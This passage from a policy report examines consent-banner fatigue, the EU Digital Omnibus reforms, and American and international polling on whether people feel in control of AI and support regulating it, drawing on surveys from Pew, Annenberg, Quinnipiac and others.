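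When asked who was responsible for protecting privacy, survey respondents put the government and the data protection authority first, themselves second, and companies and the international community level in third. People who hold the government more responsible than companies might well blame it when protection is irritating or does not work, but that is a guess, because the survey did not ask whom people blamed for banners.

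Banners may also help the law, because for many people they may be the only place where they ever use it. Eighty-three percent of respondents had never exercised their rights in any of the seven ways the survey listed, such as asking a company what data it held. Asked which rights they intended to use in future, respondents put refusing cookies clearly first, at 4.0 out of 7 compared with about 3 for each of the others.

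None of these studies compared people who had seen many consent banners with people who had seen few, so they cannot show whether exposure lowers support for the GDPR. Researchers could test this by giving software that answers banners automatically to a randomly chosen half of participants, then asking everyone some months later what they think of the law and whom they blame for banners. If fatigue erodes support, those given the software should view the law more favorably than the others.

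### Fatigue as a reason to change the law

Whatever the public thinks, consent fatigue has already become an official argument for rewriting the rules. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that it presented as simplification. The Commission's staff wrote that dealing with cookie fatigue was "long overdue". The proposal would change consent in five ways:

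- Websites would no longer need consent for certain low-risk purposes, including counting their own visitors and keeping the service secure.
- People could refuse with a single click wherever a site asks for consent.
- After a refusal, a site could not ask again for six months.
- People could set their preferences once, for example in their browser, and websites would have to obey the signal.
- News organisations and other media could ignore the signal and go on asking, to protect their income from advertising.

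Commission staff estimate that 60 percent of cookies would no longer need consent, and they assume that half of private websites and 80 percent of public ones could drop their banners. The cookie estimate is weak support for the banner assumption, because a site needs a banner if even one of its cookies requires consent, and a site funded by targeted advertising would still have several that do.

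Commission staff report that in a 2016 Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, 69 percent of people thought browsers should by default stop their information from being shared. Such a default would spare people both the banners and the trouble of changing a setting. The staff write that they did not keep this option because it would conflict with the aim of making enough data available. So the Commission cited people's weariness as a reason for reform but rejected the remedy most of them had favoured. The survey is old, and people might answer differently if they thought websites would start charging. Still, it is evidence that people who dislike consent requests want less tracking rather than weaker protection.

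### Objections to the proposal

Data protection authorities supported the package's measures on consent fatigue but objected to much of the rest. In February 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion. According to the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), they strongly supported a legal solution to consent fatigue, including signals that a browser could send automatically. They also wanted an exception for advertising based on a page's content rather than on its reader, which would give companies a reason to stop tracking. But they urged lawmakers to reject a narrower definition of personal data, because it would leave some data outside the GDPR.

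The package would also confirm that companies may use personal data to develop and run AI systems on the basis of "legitimate interest", a legal ground that does not require consent. The authorities thought this unnecessary, since companies can already rely on that ground in some cases. This is a data protection rule, not AI oversight, but it would remove a choice that had never contributed to banner fatigue. Fatigue is a reason to ask people fewer trivial questions, but it does not justify letting companies train AI on their data without asking.

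EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights organisations, argued that officials who concentrate on the wording and design of cookie banners miss the tracking itself. Companies can also recognise people without cookies, for instance by the technical characteristics of their devices. The Capitol Forum's *EU Cookie Banner Cleanup Plan Faces Conflicting Pushback* reports that some EDRi members were also debating whether the browser signal, a single web-wide setting, could steer people into accepting all cookies everywhere, when the GDPR requires consent to be specific.

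Bruegel's criticism is that many browser makers could make the new setting as confusing as the old banners because they profit from personal data. Past attempts give some reason for caution. More than 15 years ago, several browsers introduced a "Do Not Track" signal, but the advertising industry ignored it, as Dachwitz (2026) recalls in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*. In 2023, the Commission asked companies to simplify their banners voluntarily, and that also failed.

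### What the member states did with it

Member state governments have rejected the browser signal, the provision that would have relieved people most. Germany and France opposed it, warning that it would damage the European economy. Dachwitz reports that a draft leaked in June 2026 already deleted the whole article. Max Schrems of the privacy group noyb said that the Commission finally wanted to abolish cookie banners, but Google and some governments were now determined to keep them.

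On 21 October 2026 the Council, which represents the governments, agreed its negotiating position. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, and White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, describe the main differences from the proposal:

| | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Browser signal | Websites must obey it, except media | Rejected |
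| Purposes that need no consent | A longer list than now | A longer list than now |
| Asking again | Not for six months after a refusal | Not for four months after either answer |
| Definition of personal data | Narrower | Unchanged, with new standards for data stripped of names |
| Using personal data to train AI | Allowed on legitimate interest | Allowed on legitimate interest |

None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the Council and the Commission. Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the camps in the Parliament were still far apart in October.

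If the Council's position becomes law, there will be fewer banners, mainly because companies will need to ask for consent to fewer things. Rudl expects this to make some tracking easier. Consent fatigue would then have weakened one protection because officials, governments and companies cited it. There is no sign in these documents that the public demanded weaker rules.

### Rules that ask nothing of the individual

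Privacy groups and companies agree on one lesson from consent banners, that people don't tire of a rule if it doesn't require them to do anything. But a law can remove the banners either by forbidding tracking or by allowing it without consent, so the lesson doesn't help decide how strict the law should be. Privacy groups apply it to argue for forbidding tracking, while industry groups use consent fatigue to argue for allowing it without consent. The 69 percent in the 2016 survey wanted something closer to a ban.

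The Dutch survey suggests a broader lesson. The people who complained about school photographs and club records resented having to obey the law as employees and volunteers; they were not tired of giving consent. To prevent that resentment, a rule would also have to avoid burdening ordinary people in those roles. Requiring safety tests from the handful of companies that build frontier models would meet that condition, but requiring every school and sports club to document its use of AI would not.

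However, a rule can be weakened even if it never irritates the public. The GDPR requires organisations to report data breaches to the authorities unless a breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Authorities received an average of 363 reports a day in the year to January 2025, and most people never hear of them. Yet the Omnibus would limit the duty to breaches that are likely to cause a high risk, because companies found it burdensome. The data protection authorities supported the change, and it may well be sensible.

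The same has happened to AI oversight. A separate part of the Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed deadlines in the EU's AI Act (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). Most duties in the AI Act, unlike those in the cookie rules, fall on the companies that build or use AI systems, so people had little reason to be tired of them.

A rule that people never notice does not annoy them, but they may not know it exists and are unlikely to object when someone weakens it. The companies it regulates, meanwhile, know exactly what it costs them. A regulator could reduce this problem by publishing what it finds, such as a dangerous model that failed a safety test before release. People would then see some benefit from the rule without having to click on anything.

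## Do people feel powerless about AI too, and do they still want it overseen?

Most Americans feel they have little control over AI in their lives, and in 2026 about two thirds of Americans wanted more regulation of it. It is harder to say whether feeling powerless affects support for regulation, because pollsters usually don't publish how the answers to the two questions overlap.

### Control over AI in one's own life

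The best figures on how much control people feel they have over AI come from a Pew survey of 5,023 adults in June 2025, reported in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025). Fifty-seven percent said they had not too much control, or none, over the use of AI in their lives, 30 percent said they had some, and 13 percent said they had a great deal or quite a bit. Asked whether they would like more control, 61 percent said yes, 17 percent were comfortable with what they had, and 21 percent were not sure.

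People feel less powerless about AI than about their data, since 73 percent told Pew in 2023 that they had little or no control over what companies collect. If resignation means wanting more control while having little, it must also be less common for AI than for the data marketers collect, where it reached 74 percent. Pew did not publish how many people gave both answers about AI, but the totals put the share between 18 and 57 percent, or about 35 percent if the answers were unrelated. Part of the difference may come from the questions, because Pew let people say they were not sure and the resignation surveys did not.

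The share who wanted more control over AI rose from 55 percent in 2024 to 61 percent in 2025. The "not sure" share fell from 26 to 21 percent, while the "comfortable" share fell only from 19 to 17 percent, so most of the change seems to come from undecided people making up their minds. Among people with a view, the share wanting more control rose from about 74 to 78 percent.

Pew's question is about everyday AI. Search engines now show AI summaries above the results without users asking for them, and 60 percent of adults read these summaries, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). People may feel they have no control over this and not mind very much. In the 2025 survey, 73 percent were willing to let AI help them at least a little with daily tasks. Answers to Pew's question also don't show whether people feel able to influence what the companies build next, a feeling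 closer to political efficacy.

*U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes an older British survey in which a large majority felt unable to influence the development of AI, and many thought that technology companies and governments had too much say. The American researchers planned to investigate whether people who feel they lack political power are more distrustful of the institutions that would govern AI.

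### Resigned chatbot users

Some people extend their resignation about data to chatbots. *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025) sorted chatbot users' comments into four attitudes: cautious, inquisitive, privacy-dismissive and resigned. One resigned user wrote, "If I want the latest tech, I have to sell my soul/privacy." Another reasoned that companies harvest your data "no matter what you do if you have a phone", so using a chatbot makes no difference.

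Privacy-dismissive users, who put convenience first, often criticised strict privacy regulation. The study does not describe the resigned users that way. This fits the idea that resigned people still want protection and indifferent people don't. However, the evidence comes from sorting comments, concerns privacy rules rather than AI oversight, and cannot show how common either attitude is.

Resignation is also easy to confuse with indifference in this research. *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026), an interview study of people who talk to AI companions, classifies one participant as resigned who said they didn't "really care too much" because the data was probably unimportant in the long run. Turow and colleagues' test would exclude this person, who shows no sign of wanting control. The study itself describes such remarks as a mixture of trust, optimism and a sense that the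 data is insignificant, which is far from giving up. By contrast, Meng and colleagues describe exhaustion among Chinese smartphone users who gave up once AI could infer facts about them. They note that each new kind of tracking made people see the permissions they had granted years earlier in a worse light.

People can feel powerless about AI for reasons unrelated to their data. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, expects self-driving trucks to take his job. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he says in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

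### Support for oversight in 2026

American polls in 2026 agree closely on the direction of support for AI oversight, though their questions differed. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 65 percent of 1,330 adults surveyed between 17 February and 20 March said too little, 26 percent about right and 8 percent too much. Between 16 June and 19 July, 68 percent of 1,320 adults said too little. Most respondents took part both times, and the rise is small enough to be chance.

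*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, reports that by October 66 percent of respondents wanted more regulation, up six points from December 2025, and 12 percent wanted less. Over the same months, the share who put AI among the five issues they most wanted the president and Congress to work on rose from 7 to 21 percent, though 61 percent named inflation.

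Two other questions often reported in the news as evidence of demand for regulation are weaker evidence than they look. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes an Associated Press and NORC poll of 2,140 adults, run from 24 to 28 September. Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But people can think AI is developing too fast without wanting a law to slow it, and they can think human control is important without supporting a particular rule.

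Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, asked the most demanding question. Eighty-six percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9 percent opposed it. Support for this binding oversight was higher than for "more regulation" in general. However, slower development may not seem like much of a drawback to the roughly two thirds of the public who already think AI is moving too fast. A question that mentioned more expensive services or lost jobs would be a harder test.

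Daily use of AI is a poor predictor of opinion on regulating it. In the Annenberg centre's summer survey, 63 percent of heavy users said the government had done too little, compared with 71 percent of people who had not used AI in the past month. Navigator found that 62 percent of frequent users wanted more regulation, as did 57 percent of people who said they love the technology.

Personal data is a large part of what worries people about AI. The Annenberg centre asked about AI's likely effect on 13 areas of life, some in the spring and some in the summer, and respondents were most negative about personal privacy and data security. Sixty-nine percent expected a negative effect and 6 percent a positive one. In February 2026, 71 percent told Pew that AI would make their personal information less secure. People who feel they have lost control of their data therefore have an obvious reason to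 get involved in the politics of AI, although these totals do not show whether they do.

### Support outside the United States

People outside the United States also support regulating AI. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They asked people to rate their agreement that AI requires regulation on a scale from 1 to 7. Average agreement was well above the midpoint in every country, highest in China, Britain and the United States and lowest in South Africa and India. The samples came from a commercial online panel with quotas for age, gender and education, so they may miss people who are seldom online, which matters most in the poorer countries.

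Agreeing that something "requires regulation" is easy, so Lundgren and Tallberg also asked each respondent to choose between nine pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing and war. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at people's safety or at innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. Differences in how often people picked proposals with a given feature therefore show that feature's effect.

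Safety mattered most to respondents, who chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. They preferred government rules to company rules by only about 3 points, and international rules to national ones by about the same. The preference for safety held in every country except China, where respondents also leaned towards safety but too weakly to be sure. Respondents in Britain, Germany, China and the United States preferred that governments write the rules. Brazilians slightly preferred companies, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference.

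One result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people want an outside check on whoever holds power. Respondents preferred government rules for AI in policing and war, where the government uses the technology, but had no preference between governments and firms in the workplace, where firms use it. The Hong Kong survey by Liu and colleagues raised the same difficulty about data. These respondents seem either not to see the conflict of interest or to think that a technology company writing the rules for police surveillance would be worse. The second view seems quite reasonable.

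### Advanced AI

Most of these questions refer only to "AI" and leave respondents to picture a chatbot, a robot or a weapon. Unprompted, people mostly raise everyday concerns. Kennedy and colleagues asked those who rated the risks of AI as high to explain why in their own words, and the most common answer was that it weakens human skills and connections. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* reports that voters leaned towards economic disruption when asked whether that or AI falling out of human control worried them more. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent worried more about people using AI to do harm and 33 percent worried more about AI agents doing harm on their own.

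When pollsters raise the subject, though, fear of advanced AI is widespread. Thirty-eight percent told Quinnipiac they were very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and another 35 percent were somewhat concerned. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from September 2026, found that most Americans worry AI models will act on their own to harm people.

Support for oversight is at least as high for advanced AI as for AI in general. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, in which 86 percent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Eighty-four percent said Congress should make sure that someone addresses the risk of losing control of AI. The differences between the parties were also unusually small:

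| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July) | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| AI is developing too quickly (Labow, September) | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Want more regulation of AI (Navigator Research, October) | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| Want an off switch for the most powerful systems (AI Policy Institute, June) | 88% | 83% | 5 |

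Some of that agreement comes from the format, because the institute, an advocacy group, asked people whether they agreed with statements that sound like common sense. Two groups that are both above 80 percent also can't differ by much. A Republican who dislikes regulators can want an off switch without wanting anyone in Washington to inspect it. The small gap is decent evidence that loss of control is not yet a partisan issue, but weak evidence that a bill on it would attract both parties.

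Opinion on *stopping* advanced AI is much less settled and depends heavily on the question. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a halt to superhuman AI, reported that just under two thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. When Quinnipiac offered four options a year later, only 30 percent chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, while 47 percent chose to slow down. In an academic survey from June 2024, reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2024), 29 percent favoured stopping powerful AI immediately and forbidding it for the time being. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a study of voters in which over half opposed companies building superintelligent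 AI at all.

| What people could support | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies show they can control it | June 2026 | 82% |
| An immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe | October 2025 | Just under two thirds |
| Opposition to companies building superintelligent AI | October 2026 | Over half |
| Stopping until safety can be evaluated, as one of four options | September 2026 | 30% |
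| Stopping immediately, with no condition for starting again | June 2024 | 29% |

When asked, 82 percent of people agree that companies must first show advanced AI is safe, but only 30 percent choose a halt when slowing down is also an option. Both results may reflect the same opinion, since someone who thinks companies could meet the safety condition in reasonable time can support it and still reject a halt. A government that treated the 82 percent as a mandate for stopping AI would probably find that much of that support was for something milder.

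The Future of Life Institute's survey also touches on surveillance realism, Dencik and Cable's idea that people don't protest against surveillance because they have stopped imagining an alternative. A majority of Americans believed that superhuman AI will be developed, while smaller groups expected technical obstacles or the government to prevent it. Yet nearly three quarters wanted development to be slow and heavily regulated. More than a fifth of the public must therefore think this technology is coming whatever they do and still want strict rules for it. This does not count against surveillance realism, because the survey offered strict rules as an option, so respondents did not have to imagine them.

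### Felt control and support in the same people

Demand for control over AI rose by six points between 2024 and 2025, and demand for regulation rose by six points between December 2025 and October 2026. These increases don't show that people who feel they are losing control are turning to the state. They come from different samples, asked different questions in different years, and Pew measured whether people wanted more control, not whether they felt powerless. News about AI could have raised both demands. The share of Americans who had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 40 to 47 percent between 2024 and 2025, and in the autumn of 2026 Quinnipiac introduced its poll by referring to recent warnings about rogue AI agents.

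No published study compares how much control people feel they have over AI in their own lives with how much those same people support regulating it, as Detter's student project did for data. Three studies come close.

The closest measure of powerlessness about AI is the fear that AI itself will escape control. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) analysed a survey about AI and European Union rules with a Bayesian network, a model that estimates how likely each answer is, given a person's other answers. Among people who thought current regulation was not strict enough, 59.8 percent were strongly concerned about AI becoming uncontrollable, compared with 28.7 percent of those who thought regulation was appropriate. Optimists about resignation would expect a difference in this direction. But it is a correlation, and a person can fear that nobody will control AI while feeling able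 to manage it in her own life.

In the same study, 93.4 percent of people who thought existing regulation was not strict enough supported legal requirements for AI, as did 72.9 percent of those who thought it was too strict. A simple question about legal rules therefore does little to distinguish the two groups.

Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents who found AI's consequences unpredictable, or who expected AI to affect them personally, had a stronger preference for safety over innovation than other respondents. Finding AI unpredictable is related to feeling powerless, since it is hard to feel in charge of something one cannot foresee. But the researchers did not vary how unpredictable AI seemed to people, so something else about them, such as general anxiety about change, could explain both their view of AI and their preference for safety.

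Only the third study is an experiment. Jungherr and colleagues randomly assigned 1,985 Americans to four groups in June 2024. One group read about campaigns using AI to deceive voters, another about campaigns using it to run their offices, and a third about campaigns using it to reach voters, while the fourth read nothing. Compared with reading nothing, reading about deception made people more likely to say they had lost personal control and raised the share who wanted to stop the development of powerful AI from 29 to 38 percent.

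That does not show that the loss of control caused the demand for a halt. Deception also worried people and seemed to them to break the rules of fair campaigning, and either reaction could have moved them without any feeling of powerlessness. But the experiment does count against a strong form of the pessimistic view, in which feeling powerless about AI mainly makes people give up on rules. If that were true, news that lowered people's sense of control should not have raised support for the most drastic rule on the list by nine points. A pessimist can still reply that support might have risen further if people had felt less powerless, or that agreeing to a halt in an online survey commits people to nothing.

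Jungherr and colleagues' data could settle part of this without a new survey. They measured felt control and support for a halt in the same people, so anyone with the data could check whether, among the 497 who read nothing, those who felt less control were more supportive of a halt. Pew's 2024 work could also help, and is better suited to studying the wider public. It asked about control over AI in people's own lives, confidence in the government, and regulation. On regulation, RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* reports that 58 percent thought the government had not gone far enough and 21 percent thought it had gone too far. If the same respondents answered all three questions, their answers could be cross-tabulated in an afternoon.

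Neither dataset could show which attitude came first, because pollsters would have to follow the same people over time to find out. The Annenberg centre already does this. It interviewed 1,241 people in both the spring and the summer of 2026, and would need only to add a question on felt control. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, a Rutgers report, draws on a monitor that has surveyed Americans three times since October 2024, most recently with 5,154 adults. Whoever adds the question should also ask how worried people are, which Detter's analysis of data privacy left out.

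### Distrust of the government and the companies

Americans who want AI regulated mostly doubt that their government will do it well. In February 2026 Pew found that 67 percent of 5,119 adults had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 percent in 2024. Fifty-nine percent had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same as in 2024.

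Other polls have found similar results. In May, 67 percent of Americans told CBS News (2026) that government policy probably or certainly would not ensure the proper use of AI. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63 percent of registered voters in January lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, a view that has hardly changed since 2023.

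Seventy-eight percent of respondents told CBS News that AI companies were trying to give themselves more power, although 71 percent also thought they were trying to make scientific and medical advances. Seventy-four percent told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. This mistrust could raise demand for a regulator because people blame the companies, rather than because they want a regulator to exercise the control they lack.

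In early 2026, 74 percent of Democrats lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI, compared with 61 percent of Republicans. In the same weeks, 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans told the Annenberg centre that the government had done too little. This is the opposite of what we would expect if distrust of government put people off regulation. Together, the two surveys imply that at least half of all Democrats held both views.

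One reason is that "no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively" can mean that it won't try. Stephanie Stewart, a Utah science teacher quoted in Fortune, complains that President Trump's administration will let the companies "do whatever they want". She lacks confidence because she wants rules and isn't getting them, so her distrust can hardly weaken her wish for them. Someone who thinks officials could never understand a frontier model, let alone restrain its maker, would give Pew the same answer, but for that person distrust might well become a reason to stop asking for rules.

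Evidence is mixed on whether individuals who trust their government more are more likely to support AI oversight. Across their seven countries, Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between trust in government and thinking AI requires regulation, after controlling for other characteristics. Ideology made no difference either, but people who saw AI as a high risk or knew more about it were more supportive of regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), using a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans, found that those who trusted the government more were more willing to slow AI development or ban some advanced systems.

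The two studies asked about different measures. Nearly anyone can agree that AI needs some kind of regulation, but a ban gives the state a great deal of power, so people who distrust the state have more reason to hesitate. Distrust may therefore weaken support for the strongest measures without reducing the general wish for oversight. That would hurt efforts to halt advanced AI by law but matter much less for safety tests.

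### Confidence follows the White House

The national figure for confidence in government has barely changed because the parties have swapped places. Pew's shares for people with little or no confidence are:

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans, on the government regulating AI | 70% | 61% |
| Democrats, on the government regulating AI | 54% | 74% |
| Republicans, on companies developing AI responsibly | 60% | 53% |
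| Democrats, on companies developing AI responsibly | 59% | 65% |

Each party had more confidence in the government when its own president was in office, Joe Biden in 2024 and Donald Trump in 2026. Democrats' confidence fell by 20 points, while Republicans' rose by nine. Democrats may have moved further because Trump opposes much of the regulation they want, and not only because he is a Republican. The gap between the parties' confidence in companies also grew, from almost nothing to 12 points, perhaps because people now see the AI industry as allied with the administration.

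Support for strict measures may also depend on which party holds the presidency. When Jungherr and colleagues surveyed partisans in June 2024, 39 percent of Republicans and 28 percent of Democrats who had read nothing about AI in campaigns wanted to halt AI development. Two years later, Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to want more regulation. The questions differed and the 2024 samples were not representative, so this is only weak evidence, but the current party gap may not be permanent.

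These figures are a poor measure of political efficacy, whatever moves them. A Democrat whose confidence collapsed between 2024 and 2026 thinks this government doesn't listen to people like her, but she may expect the next one to. Most people's resignation about data grew out of years of dealing with companies that never face an election, so these people have no similar change to look forward to.

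### Who should do the overseeing

Distrust shows more clearly in whom people would choose to oversee AI than in whether they want it overseen. When Navigator asked people to pick up to three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, 48 percent chose independent experts outside both government and industry, 33 percent a new federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration, 21 percent AI companies, and 21 percent an international organisation such as one run by the United Nations. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, international scientific organisations came first, ahead of national regulators and independent scientific bodies, and AI companies came fourth.

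Support for politicians as overseers of AI is low. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 11 percent of voters thought the president should regulate AI, about as many as thought nobody should. In the September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 23 percent trusted the Democratic Party more to handle AI, 21 percent the Republican Party, and 39 percent neither. A bipartisan government agency has more support. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74 percent of voters wanted one to regulate AI in a poll for Harvard's Center for American Political Studies.

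Words such as "independent" and "bipartisan" make almost anything sound better, so these figures overstate support for the options described that way. The polls also don't show that distrustful people are the ones choosing experts. The totals would fit just as well if everybody liked experts, regardless of distrust. But voters firmly reject the president and the parties while still wanting AI overseen, which supports the distrust explanation.

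Distrust of the current federal government has not led most people to prefer that states take the lead on regulating AI. When the Annenberg centre asked in the spring who should lead, 52 percent said the federal government, 15 percent said state governments, and 33 percent were unsure. Democrats had the least confidence in the federal government, but 57 percent of them wanted it to lead, compared with 47 percent of Republicans. Democrats seem to want a federal overseer that the president does not control.

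"Independent experts" could mean inspectors with legal power to examine a company's models and keep them off the market, or a panel that writes reports. Only the inspectors would be AI oversight, since nobody can force a company to meet the panel's standards. An agency that can compel companies needs a law, which has to come from the Congress and president whom people trust so little. Poll respondents who choose experts to keep politicians out may not have noticed that politicians would have to set up the agency, appoint the experts and pay them.

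Seventeen percent of Navigator's respondents trusted none of the bodies on the list. They are the most likely to resemble the man on the recipe site, who wants strict rules for AI but expects nothing from whoever enforces them. Even if all of them wanted more regulation, they would make up only about a quarter of the respondents who did.

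## Does support for oversight turn into votes, complaints and organising?

Americans have rarely acted on their wish for stricter rules on personal data or AI, mainly, it seems, because other issues matter more to them. Resignation may also hold them back, but the main evidence on voting and mobilisation doesn't measure it. The clearest exception is local opposition to data centres, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI. Voters voted against them in 40 of 41 local ballot contests in November 2026, though electricity bills may have mattered more to those voters than AI did.

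### Why supporters may do nothing

In 1968 the political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook summarised the decision to vote as R = pB − C + D. A person votes if R is above zero. B is how much better off she would be if her side won, p is the chance that her vote decides the result, C is the time and trouble of voting, and D is the satisfaction of doing her duty. The same formula applies to signing a petition or going to a public meeting.

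For AI oversight, pB (the chance that one person's action decides the outcome, times that person's benefit from it) is small for nearly everyone. In a national election, p is close to zero. A voter also chooses one candidate for all issues at once, so someone who agrees with one candidate about AI and another about food prices has to decide which matters more. Safer frontier models would protect the whole population, including people who did nothing to bring them about, so each person can leave the work to others. The few companies that would have to pay for safety tests have a much stronger reason to lobby.

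Resignation should work mainly by lowering the influence a person thinks she has. But resigned and confident voters are equally unlikely to decide a Senate race, so the resigned voter is right to think her vote won't matter. Resignation therefore makes a difference to voting only if confident people overestimate their influence or feel a stronger duty to take part. It could matter more for joining a campaign, since few people give up their evenings for one they expect to fail.

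### Where AI ranks among voters' priorities

AI came near the bottom of voters' priorities in 2026 when pollsters made them pick one, and nearer the middle when they could name as many as they liked. In May, 1 percent of 1,500 likely voters in closely contested congressional districts picked AI as the top priority for Congress (Navigator Research, *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines*, 2026). In October, about 4 in 10 registered voters wanted new AI laws to be a high priority for the next Congress (Sanders and Catalini, *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*, 2026). Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) reports what lawmakers' staff thought voters cared about that spring.

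| Question | Who answered | AI | Another issue, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single top priority for Congress (Navigator Research, May) | Likely voters in contested districts | 1% | Government corruption, 15% |
| Voters' three most important issues (Punchbowl News, spring) | Senior congressional staff | 6% | Cost of living, 93% |
| Five most important issues (Navigator's national poll, October) | National sample | 21% | Inflation, 61% |
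| High priority for the next Congress (Sanders and Catalini, October) | Registered voters | About 40% | Cost of living, about 80% |

These figures can't show a trend, because more people name AI when they are allowed to name more issues. Navigator's national poll did repeat its question, and the share of people who put AI among their five issues tripled between December 2025 and October 2026. AI still did not decide many votes. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that on election day about 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the most important issue and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, which left roughly 3 in 10 for all other issues.

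The October figure of 4 in 10 seems high for an issue with so little effect on elections. About two thirds of Americans want more regulation of AI, so perhaps as many as six in ten of those supporters also consider it a high priority. They may not know whom to vote for. In July, 51 percent of adults told Pew Research Center that they agreed with neither party on AI policy. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 24 percent thought Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation about the same as Donald Trump, the largest such share among eight policy areas. A voter who sees no difference between the parties on AI has no reason to base her vote on it, however confident she feels about politics.

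Resignation could lead people to rank AI lower if they don't prioritise problems they think nobody can solve. But 15 percent of voters in the contested districts put government corruption first, even though they presumably distrust the institution that would have to fix it, which suggests that this effect is limited. A pollster could check by testing whether, among people equally worried about AI, those who are resigned rank it lower than those who are not.

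### Privacy as a precedent

Three quarters of Americans told Pew in 2019 that they wanted more regulation of what companies do with personal data, and nearly as many did in 2023, but Congress has not passed a comprehensive privacy law. Rohan Grover and Josh Widera point out in The Conversation's *Why people don't demand data privacy* that the broadest federal statutes date from 1974 and 1986. The first restricts federal agencies, not companies. The second extended wiretapping rules to email, before it was common for people to keep most of their messages on a company's servers.

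Congress came closest to passing a national privacy law in 2022, when a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2. The full House never voted on it. California politicians objected that it would override their state's privacy law, and members disagreed about when people should be able to sue companies. The public's wishes were not in dispute. Angrier voters might have forced a compromise, but few, if any, members seem to have lost their seats over the bill's failure.

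Grover and Widera give resignation a larger role. They describe "data disaffection", a deliberate numbness that people adopt because data collection seems inevitable, and argue that people who feel this way are more likely to accept abuses. In one of their examples, the Trump administration decided in June 2025 to give immigration officers access to a database of people on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Advocates protested, and Grover and Widera suppose that most other people shrugged, but they offer no measure of how people reacted. The Pew figure they rely on concerns people's doubts about their own precautions and is little evidence of whether they would write to a senator. Low priority and disagreement in Congress are enough to explain the missing federal law, so the precedent doesn't show that resignation delayed it.

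States have been more active. Nineteen passed privacy laws between 2018 and 2025, but Grover and Widera note that most of these laws rely on consent and leave individuals to protect themselves. Legislators who wanted to satisfy the public therefore gave people more consent decisions to make. The Dutch survey by Strycharz and colleagues found that few people use such privacy rights, though some may never have had an occasion to.

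California voters approved stronger privacy protections when they could decide the matter directly. In 2018 Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, collected enough signatures to put a privacy law on the state ballot. He withdrew it when the legislature passed the California Consumer Privacy Act instead. Two years later he put a stronger law on the ballot as Proposition 24. It let people correct their data and limit the use of sensitive details, and it created a state agency to enforce the rules. It also barred legislators from amending the law in ways that went against its purpose. It passed with about 9.4 million votes, or 56 percent.

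California voters clearly approved Proposition 24, a data privacy measure, in 2020, but the 56 percent who voted yes fell 19 points short of the share of Americans who had told Pew the year before that they wanted more regulation. Part of the gap comes from comparing one state with the country, and part from the campaign, in which voters heard arguments against a specific text, some of them from privacy advocates. The American Civil Liberties Union's California branches opposed the proposition because they thought it too weak and feared that companies could charge people more for privacy. Some of the 44 percent who voted no may therefore have wanted a stricter law.

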